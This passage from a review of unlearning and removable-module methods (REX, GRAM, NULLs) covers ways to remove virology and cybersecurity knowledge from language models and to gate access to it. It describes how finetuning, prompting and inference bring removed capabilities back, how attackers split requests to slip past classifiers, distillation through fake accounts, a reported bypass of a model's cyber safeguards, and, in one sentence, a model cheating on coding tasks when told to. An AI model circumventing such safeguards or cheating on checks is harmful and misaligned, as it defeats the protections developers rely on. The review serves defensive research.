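Jin and colleagues removed the life-science material from the finetuning data, so the cut model is very unlikely to have learned 30 points' worth of hazardous biology from that data. Most of that knowledge must already have been in the remaining weights.

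In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, finetuning seems to have undone REX's RMU-style cleanup and left the effect of the cut in place. Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% after the cut and before the cleanup, and finetuning after the cleanup brought it back to 63.0%. The corresponding scores for Intern-S2 were 64.3% and 64.6%.

The match may be partly a coincidence, since Jin and colleagues did not finetune a model that had been cut but not cleaned up. In Gemma 4 and in all three cybersecurity experiments, the cut model stayed below its pre-cleanup score, so some of the cleanup's effect survived in those cases.

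Another comparison suggests that the cut lasts. Jin and colleagues applied the same cleanup to the original models, without cutting them, and then finetuned those too. In biology, the uncut models ended 15.8 to 16.4 points higher than the cut models. The cut therefore made a real and fairly consistent difference, but a much smaller one than the difference between 32.4% and 83.2%.

The cut probably also did lasting damage to the model's knowledge of harmless biology. In the headline version of Qwen3.5, accuracy on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, and finetuning raised it only to 72.8%. The lack of life-science material in the finetuning data may partly explain the incomplete recovery, but the removed experts evidently held more than hazardous knowledge.

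It is less clear why attaching the experts during finetuning helps so much. Jin and colleagues argue that the router sends text related to the hazardous subject to the removable experts, so whatever the model learns from it is removed with them. That explanation is incomplete for biology, because the finetuning data had little such text. Attaching the experts may also help because they already let the model handle biology, so repairing the parts that the cleanup scrambled improves the model less during training.

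Intern-S2 fits this second explanation. Before finetuning, attaching the experts restored its biology score only to 61.9%, which left much for training to repair. It also had the largest rise in the headline setting, from 29.6% to 55.0%. With only three models, though, the pattern could have other causes.

### REX against other methods after finetuning

The other unlearning methods have no experts to attach, so the fairest comparison is with the cut REX model finetuned directly. The table shows WMDP scores in percent. The last column gives the lowest score after finetuning among the methods that had not badly damaged the model.

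| | REX before finetuning | REX, experts attached | REX, cut model finetuned | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 75.6 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 60.8 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 35.9 | 40.6 |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 35.9 | 40.1 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 |

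With the experts attached, REX had the lowest score in all six cases, by 20 to 33 points in biology. With the cut model on its own, REX's lead in biology shrank to between 5 and 13 points. In cybersecurity, the lead was 4 to 5 points for two models and disappeared in Gemma 4, where a method that deletes nothing did equally well.

The reductions in cybersecurity scores look more durable overall, but the original models also had less cybersecurity capability to remove. Finetuning lowered the score of the untouched Qwen3.5 from 57.6% to 55.3%, which helps explain why the main version of REX scored slightly lower after finetuning than before.

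Jin and colleagues did not finetune any of these models on hazardous text, so REX has no result comparable to the tests of SGTM, GRAM and NULLs. A developer would publish the model after finetuning it with the experts attached and then removing them. Jin and colleagues did not finetune that version again, as a downloader could. An attacker with a collection of virology papers would probably do better than the 63.0% that the cut Qwen3.5 model reached without them.

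## Ways the capability can return without the removed branch

Relearning tests involve changing the model's weights, but a capability can also return without any change to them. A user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, the model can infer it from what it still knows, or a larger model may have enough general ability to need little of it. Models trained on filtered data have the same weaknesses, so even a cut that matches filtering perfectly will have them.

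### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Language models can often do a task that was not in their training data if the prompt explains it, an ability called in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that because of this ability, removing knowledge from a model is not enough to control what people do with the model.

Their example is a model that knows a few basic features of animals and three concepts built from them:

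cat = ears + eyes + tail

tiger = cat + big + striped

zebra = big + striped + gallops

Even if a developer removes the concept "tiger" completely, the model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can restore "tiger" by explaining that a tiger is a big striped cat. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" or "striped", and the model would then lose the concept "zebra" too.

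If M is the original model, M′ the model after removal, and q a question about the forbidden subject, the claim is

M′(explanation + q) ≈ M(q)

This holds even for exact unlearning, because a model that never read about tigers can understand the same explanation. So the weakness is in the never-trained standard, and a better cut would not fix it.

The paper has no experiments. Tigers are an easy case because one sentence in the prompt is enough. For a subject like virology, the prompt would have to supply many facts and techniques.

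O'Brien and colleagues tested in-context learning on the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, which had been trained without text about biological threats. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

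When given a paper's abstract, the filtered models could answer questions about a subject they had barely been trained on. This shows little about how much they would help an attacker, because a person with the same abstract could also have found the answers. A more informative test would use questions that non-experts still get wrong after reading the paper. The filtered models' lack of background knowledge might matter more on such a test.

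O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that trains adapters to scramble the model's internal vectors for hazardous text. It made correct answers harder to get from the model, even with the abstract in the prompt. A developer could therefore combine circuit breaking with filtering, or probably with a cut. But finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, and no defence they tested held when the model was both finetuned and given the abstract.

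Prompts can also draw out knowledge that is still in the weights. Ghosal and colleagues checked for this in NULLs by searching automatically for prompts that made the model reproduce passages from the Harry Potter books. They measured

compression ratio = length of the passage / length of the shortest prompt that produces it

If a 20-token prompt produces a 60-token passage, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 3, and much of the passage must have come from the weights. With the books' mask blocked, the ratio was about the same as for a model that had never seen the books. The test therefore found no sign of leftover text that clever prompting could extract, but it doesn't cover prompts that supply the missing knowledge.

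### Inferring it from what remains

When Ghosal and colleagues blocked a Wikipedia article's mask, the model kept the facts that a retrained model also got right. They call these inferred facts, because the model can presumably work them out from shared knowledge or a similar article. For example, if only one article gives the language of a small town's newspaper, a model that knows the town is in Portugal will probably guess the language correctly.

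If a model can infer a fact from other things it learned, deleting the branch that learned the article stating that fact can't remove it. The developer would also have to remove the knowledge the model uses for the inference, which may come from many other articles that nobody wants to remove.

Some of the inferred facts may not have required real reasoning. A fact counts as known even if its truth ratio is just above 1, so lucky guesses can qualify. Ghosal and colleagues used software to check whether each fact appeared in other articles, and the software may have missed facts that were worded differently. The facts are also single details from an encyclopedia, so the result doesn't show whether a model could work out a laboratory method it had never read about.

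A model can also score above chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, where chance is 25%. They therefore left out questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a separate version, they scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. So a model that scores somewhat above chance on the ordinary test after its branch is removed may be using clues in the answers rather than leftover knowledge.

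Genuine inference is harder to guard against because a developer can't list every dangerous conclusion in advance. As Shumailov and colleagues point out, it isn't always obvious what a model can conclude from harmless knowledge. Larger models that reason through several steps can probably infer more than the 1-billion-parameter NULLs model, which only had to fill in blanks.

### Better general ability in larger models

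As Roland and colleagues note, larger GRAM models are still better at a removed subject than smaller ones, even though their compute ratio is lower. An example with invented losses on virology text shows how both can be true. It uses the learning curve introduced earlier, with α = 0.25 and s₀ = 0:

| | Loss, full model | Loss, cut model | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3.6 | 3.7 | (3.6/3.7)⁴ = 0.90 |
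| Large model | 2.6 | 2.9 | (2.6/2.9)⁴ = 0.65 |

The cut works better in the large model when measured by the compute ratio. But the large model still predicts virology better after the cut than the small model does, even when the small model keeps its virology module.

The real models could well show the same pattern. If the 5-billion-parameter cut model had a ratio of 0.5, it would predict virology as well as the full model of that size did halfway through training, after about 50 billion tokens of general text. The full 800-million-parameter model finished training after only about 16 billion tokens, so the half-trained larger model would probably be better at virology.

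Rathi and Radford found a similar trend when they filtered individual tokens about medicine. The larger the model, the further filtering set it back relative to an unfiltered model. This measure is also relative, so larger filtered models don't necessarily know less medicine than smaller ones.

A developer who considers a certain level of virology ability dangerous can't assume that cutting out the branch will keep every future model below that level. Absolute loss on virology papers isn't a direct measure of danger, because a larger model predicts them better partly because it has learned more about grammar, statistics and how scientists write. To find out whether a cut model is safe enough, the developer would have to test what it can help someone do.

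### When wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap

Knowledge is entangled when a capability the developer wants to remove and one that should stay both rely on it. Anthropic warns that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Roland and colleagues ask whether this could make even data filtering ineffective, because removing enough virology would also remove too much biology.

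The clearest measurements come from REX. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology from three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the fall in MMLU scores but make up only 15% of the questions. On average, accuracy on these subjects fell roughly 8 to 17 times as much as accuracy on the others, which stayed within 3 points of the original.

A comparison in Intern-S2 suggests that the cut was responsible for most of this damage. One version went through the cut and the RMU-style cleanup, and the other only through the cleanup:

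| Intern-S2 | WMDP biology | Biology and health subjects in MMLU | Other MMLU subjects | WMDP biology after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup alone | 33.3% | 85.8% | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| Cut and cleanup | 29.6% | 68.2% | 83.2% | 64.6% |

After the cleanup alone, finetuning on general instructions brought back nearly all the hazardous knowledge. The cleanup alone looks better in the first three columns because it lowered the WMDP score almost as far and left ordinary biology intact. It probably did so little damage to neighbouring subjects because it had only suppressed the hazardous knowledge.

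The Gemma 4 results fit this explanation. Ordinary RMU lowered that model's accuracy on the biology and health subjects to 60.4%, about the same as REX's 59.8%, and RMU also withstood finetuning better in Gemma 4 than in the other two models. With only three models, this is weak evidence that lasting removal has to damage neighbouring subjects, but it shows that the damage can occur without cutting out a branch.

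Some of the damage may come from the choice of comparison text. Jin and colleagues chose the experts by comparing hazardous biology with educational web pages, so they may have picked experts that handle biology in general. Comparing hazardous biology with harmless biology might identify a narrower set, although some experts could still handle both.

The results from *Deep Ignorance* are more encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main part of training, with only minor effects on tests of general ability, including high-school and college biology. In another version, they kept the amount of scientific text similar by replacing some of the removed documents with ones that contained suspicious terms but that a classifier had judged harmless. However, the models were fairly weak. Even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on WMDP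 biology, whereas the REX models started at around 80%, so there was much less expert knowledge to separate.

The good scores on general text in the GRAM experiments are limited evidence about entanglement. Roland and colleagues report a single ratio for a mixture of web pages, code and scientific papers, so a loss confined to ordinary biology could be too small to notice in that ratio.

### Facts and skills

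The best evidence that removal works is for factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. A developer can label those documents and keep that knowledge out of the rest of the model.

There is no small set of documents to label for skills such as reasoning and programming, because a model can learn reasoning from a legal judgment, a maths proof or a detective story. These skills also help with almost every task, so a model without them would be of little use.

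The experiments on removable branches offer little evidence about skills. GRAM's Lisp module is the closest example, but the core still learned from code in other programming languages, so removing the module probably takes away Lisp's commands and conventions more than the ability to program. Pochinkov and Schoots likewise found Python hard to separate from other programming languages.

REX offers weak evidence that a damaged skill can return easily. Removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4 also lowered its school maths score, and deleting the experts accounted for 9.5 points of that drop. When Jin and colleagues finetuned the model on general instructions before deleting the experts, its maths score came back to within 2 points of the original, and the deletion lowered it by only 2.2 points. The score on hazardous cybersecurity questions rose by less than 5 points. This isn't a fair comparison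 of skills with facts, since general instructions may well include maths practice but are unlikely to teach much about hacking. In the other two models, deleting the experts hardly affected maths.

The distinction between knowledge and skill probably matters more for cybersecurity than for virology. Finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on reading code and reasoning about it, whereas WMDP consists of four-choice questions about the subject. REX lowered the three models' cybersecurity scores almost to chance, but Jin and colleagues did not test whether the models could still find or exploit a flaw. Virology also involves skills. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP tests factual knowledge and that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

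O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text or comply with harmful requests. They found that models earlier researchers had trained on data with harmful content filtered out did not consistently resist finetuning better than unfiltered ones, and that a few examples in the prompt could bring out the unwanted behaviour. They suggest that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to behave badly, so leaving out bad examples may not prevent it. Ward and colleagues' coding experiment partly supports this, since a model trained only on honest sessions still sometimes cheated when told to. The model with its cheating branch removed did not cheat, so routing may sometimes prevent unwanted behaviour better than filtering does.

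No one wants to remove in-context learning itself. A model that couldn't use new information in a prompt couldn't regain the capability this way, but it also couldn't summarise a report or follow unfamiliar instructions. Shumailov and colleagues call for ways to limit a model's reasoning about forbidden subjects whatever the prompt contains, but they don't have a method.

### Monitoring and effort

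A reader of Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. One reply was that the developer of a hosted model can monitor users' inputs. Someone who wants a model without virology knowledge to help with a dangerous virus has to supply a lot of that knowledge, which should be easier to notice than a short question. The developer can also monitor or restrict the model's search tool.

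The monitor would still be a classifier, with the weaknesses that made removal attractive. Shumailov and colleagues add that whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and that an attacker may be able to split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Attackers can also learn from refusals, since a refusal to explain one particular recipe suggests that the recipe matters. If the model infers the missing knowledge from its other knowledge, the prompt may contain nothing suspicious, although the developer can still check the answer.

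If the weights are open or stolen, the developer can't monitor how people use the model. Users can run it on their own computers, connect it to any search tool and give it any documents they like.

The other reply was that even if an advanced model could work out dangerous instructions from a huge amount of virology text, it would need far more computing power than a model that had learned the subject in training. O'Brien and colleagues make a related point about search, that the model adds little if the person could easily find the information online.

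This argument is strongest when the model only retrieves information. It is weaker when the person can find the right papers but can't understand or combine them, because the model's general ability then helps them do so. One person can also assemble a useful collection of documents and share it, so others don't have to repeat the effort. A search agent can do much of the collecting, and a narrow task may need only a few papers.

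## Using removable branches to restrict access

Even if a developer could remove virology from a model perfectly, some people, such as vaccine developers, would still need a model that knows it. With GRAM, one training run is enough, because the developer can leave the virology module on for these users and switch it off for everyone else. Roland and colleagues connect this to least privilege, an old rule in computer security that each user should have only the permissions their task requires.

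### One model for three kinds of customer

Suppose a company has trained a GRAM model with modules for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Its customers include the general public, a vetted virology laboratory, and a security company that looks for weaknesses in its clients' networks. Each gets a different capability profile:

| Customer | Core | Virology | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics |
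|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Virology laboratory | On | On | Off | Off |
| Security company | On | Off | On | Off |

The company has to choose these categories and label the text before training. Afterwards, it tests each profile, checks who its customers are and records a profile for every account. When a request arrives, the server looks up the account and sets the switches before the model processes the prompt. A prompt can't turn a module on, because the model doesn't control the switches.

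*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example of a question such a system has to handle: which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? The model can draw on everything it has learned about viruses when it uses the laboratory's profile, but it has only the core with the other two profiles, so its answer will probably be vaguer or wrong. Someone who steals the security company's password gets more help with hacking than the public gets, but no more help with viruses.

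An honest user without clearance, such as a student revising immunology, would get the same poor answer as an attacker, perhaps with no sign that it was poor. For the security company, the switch may make less difference, because much of the skill of finding software flaws is ordinary programming skill, which stays in the core.

### The argument for checking who is asking

Wybitul argues that the text of a request often can't show whether it is harmful. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can ask the same question about surface proteins in the same words. A safeguard that relies only on the text must either refuse some legitimate users or help some dangerous ones. Attackers can exploit this by splitting a plainly harmful request into several ordinary questions. They can also claim a false but reassuring background in the prompt, though faking an identity check or a professional certificate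 is harder.

Wybitul therefore proposes sorting sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, each with its own check. In the pathogen biology example, anyone can access basic knowledge, but users must prove their identity to get protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR and must have a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins. Existing identity services charge less than $2 per user.

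The system also has to recognise which category an answer belongs to. A classifier can do this, but to save time, developers often make classifiers smaller than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference in size. A separate model for each level of access would be robust, but a company might need dozens.

Wybitul's third option uses removable branches. The model would activate its virology module whenever a question required it. Software outside the model would detect the activation, check the user's clearance, and block the answer if the user had none. An attacker who kept the module from activating would also lose the knowledge stored in it. Wybitul had not tested the design.

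GRAM is simpler because the account determines the profile and no part of the system has to recognise a virology question. The disadvantage is that the system can't detect when a question would have used the missing module, so it can't inform users that an answer requires a certificate.

### Objections to access control

The most obvious drawback is the extra work for honest users. Wybitul estimates that a badly calibrated system, which demanded verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. One existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries. The burden would be uneven, because most users would never notice the system, while a microbiologist might be asked for verification in nearly every conversation.

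Wybitul acknowledges other problems. Linking real identities to questions creates a record that someone could leak or use for surveillance. Some countries don't issue the relevant certificates, so researchers there could lose access. Wybitul suggests approving them manually. In some fields, every piece of knowledge behind a harmful application may also be essential for harmless work, leaving no obvious piece to restrict.

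A certificate is also evidence of training but not of intent, so a malicious employee of the virology laboratory would pass every check. Wybitul argues that developers can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers, but offers no measurements. Wybitul describes the paper as only a high-level proposal, despite its title.

### Keeping the branch on the server

When a company hosts the model, the virology module stays in memory even while the public profile is running. The restriction is then only as strong as the identity checks, the software that sets the switches, and the security of the weights.

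The consequences depend on which of these fails. If someone steals an account, they gain one profile until the company notices and closes the account. If a bug turns on the virology module for everyone, the company can fix the bug but can't take back the answers the model has already given. If someone steals the weights, they have every module permanently.

The switches also have to cover stored results. Servers often keep and reuse the internal vectors for text they have already processed, such as a long document. If the virology module was on when the server computed those vectors, they include its contributions. Reusing them for a public account would pass on some of what the switch should withhold, so the server needs a separate store for each profile.

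Cleared users could also pass on the knowledge by collecting the model's answers about virology and training another model on them, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes distillation on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts. Identity checks would make it harder to open fake accounts with access to the virology profile, but they wouldn't stop a real laboratory from distilling the model's answers.

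A hosted model runs on the company's own computers, so the company can add other protections, such as refusal training, classifiers and logging. It can keep these in place for the laboratory, which still has no legitimate reason to ask for help with an attack.

### Deleting the branch before release

A company that publishes its weights can't check users' accounts or control who switches the virology module on. It has to delete the module before release, and the restriction then depends entirely on how much virology is left in the remaining weights. If too much is left, as it was in the cut version of Qwen3.5 after REX, the company can't recall the model.

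The virology laboratory would still need the missing module. The company could keep the full model on its own servers for cleared users and publish only the cut version, which REX also allows. It could instead send the laboratory the module as a separate file, but the file could leak. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, each module has 49.2 million parameters, or about 98 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, so anyone with access could copy it in seconds. Anyone with the public weights could attach a leaked copy and restore the capability.

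*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which discusses how to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, notes that future schemes may need the cooperation of inference providers, companies that run models for other people. As a possible middle course, a provider could run the published core and reserve the virology module for cleared customers. This would be convenient for the laboratory, but the provider could not control people who run the public model on their own computers.

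### Training and serving costs

For a company that wants several profiles, the main attraction of a modular model is its lower cost. The table compares ways of producing the five profiles in the 800-million-parameter experiment. One profile includes no dual-use subject, and the other four include one each. Parameter counts are rounded.

| Method | Training compute, relative to one ordinary model | Parameters to store |
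|---|---|---|
| Five filtered models | 5 | 4.0 billion |
| A filtered model and four finetuned copies | 1 | 4.0 billion |
| A filtered model and four LoRA adapters | 1 | 1.0 billion |
| GRAM | 1 | 1.0 billion |

GRAM's four modules add about 197 million parameters to the original 800 million. Offering all 16 profiles with filtering would require 16 training runs and 12.8 billion parameters, while GRAM would need no additional training runs or parameters. LoRA adapters can also produce all 16 combinations, but they worked less well with all four switched on.

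Running the public profile takes about as much compute as running an ordinary model of that size. Each active module adds 10% to the neurons in every MLP, so the model for a user cleared for all four subjects would have 40% more MLP neurons.

The number of people using each profile also matters. A server usually processes many requests together so that it can read the weights from memory once for all of them. Requests to separate models can't share this work, so a virology model with a few dozen users would need its own hardware, which would be idle for much of the day. With GRAM, the laboratory's requests could run alongside the public's through the same core, with the virology module applied only to the laboratory's. LoRA adapters have the same advantage.

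These figures leave out the work of labelling the text, verifying customers and testing the profiles. Each added module doubles the number of profiles. Roland and colleagues add that using GRAM in a commercial model would take significant effort, and that leading developers may prefer to avoid the complexity.

### What companies do now

Anthropic already gives users different levels of access to dangerous capabilities without removing anything from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

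When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 as the usual replacement for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes differences in test scores between the two versions, Fable and Mythos, to tasks on which Fable's safeguards step in. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

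Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* shows what the identity checks can involve. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test them | 75 | Two weeks |
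| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids | 25 | None |

The security company in the earlier example would probably apply for Red Team Access. It would need to provide proof of its work, such as an industry accreditation, and confirm that it runs background checks. Approval would cover only its own systems. To test a client's network, it would need a second approval, usually for a service in which its staff use Claude and the client receives only the finished work.

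The virology laboratory would apply to a separate programme for the life sciences, whose safeguards allow professional research while all other safeguards stay in place. For the user, this is quite similar to a capability profile. It also partly answers the complaint by Roland and colleagues in July 2026 that tiered access forces a choice between all of a model's capabilities and a model that is weaker at everything. A Fable 5.2 user now gets the strongest model for most subjects and a weaker one for flagged requests.

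The difference matters when a safeguard fails. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes how the US government placed export controls on both models in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide, and the government lifted the controls after 19 days. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos-level models. It added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

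If Fable's hacking knowledge had been stored in a module and that module had been off, anyone who bypassed the classifier would have had access only to what the core could do. That might still have been a lot, given how good the model was at programming.

Classifiers are also easier to change than modules. Anthropic replaced this one within weeks, while changing the boundaries of a GRAM module may require repeating the pretraining. Classifiers can also separate uses that depend on the same knowledge. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing users to look for software vulnerabilities but not to develop programs that exploit them. A cybersecurity module would probably contribute to both tasks, so switching it off would make the model worse at both. A developer could therefore use modules for broad subjects that most customers never need and classifiers for finer distinctions.

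As of July 2026, Anthropic had not used GRAM in any production model. In November, it attributed the difference between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to safeguards.

### What nobody has tested

Roland and colleagues do not know whether turning a GRAM model into an assistant with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation between the core and the modules. This training could easily weaken it, because the core learns some virology if examples about viruses update all the weights. A developer could keep applying GRAM's rules so that these examples mostly change the virology module. But the assistant also has to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests in every profile, including those with the module off.

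Reinforcement learning would probably make this harder. The model writes its own training text, so its solution to a general biology problem might contain unlabeled virology. Ward and colleagues used routing during reinforcement learning, but not on a model that already had separate modules for several subjects.

REX is somewhat encouraging, since finetuning brought back less of the hazardous knowledge when the removable experts were attached. But the finetuning was short, used text without life-science material, and was done on a different kind of model.

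No one has tested the method at the scale of the leading models or on practical tasks. The existing tests don't show whether the module makes the model more useful to a virologist, or whether an attacker could still get useful help with the module off.

### Keeping one subject and removing the rest

A developer who removes a list of dangerous subjects from a model leaves in any dangers that nobody thought to list. The alternative is to keep what a task requires and remove as much of the rest as possible. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends research on a version of this for cyber defence, in which a general-purpose model would offer only specific defensive functions. A security team could then use a very capable model without gaining access to its knowledge of biology or weapons.

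GRAM is not well suited to this, because its core is always on and holds all the general knowledge. Mixture-of-experts models allow much larger cuts. EMO, which learns to group its experts by document, kept nearly all its accuracy on a subject with only a quarter of its experts. The smaller model needs much less memory, and that alone may justify making it.

The more important measurement for safety is how much the smaller model still knows about the removed subjects, because its attention heads and token embeddings learned from all the training text. As with any other cut, a developer would have to test the model on those subjects before and after finetuning.

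Selective pruning could also be used to keep one subject and remove the rest. If the retain data were text on cyber defence and the forget data were everything else, Pochinkov and Schoots's score would pick out the neurons that matter least for cyber defence. But removing them would probably damage the model's knowledge of cyber defence and leave some knowledge of other subjects, much as happened when they removed code.

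A narrow model would still need general skills. A model that helps defend networks has to read code and reason about how an attacker might break in, and an attacker could use the same abilities. Narrowing a model is therefore better at removing unrelated dangerous knowledge, such as virology from a security tool, than at preventing misuse of the knowledge it keeps.
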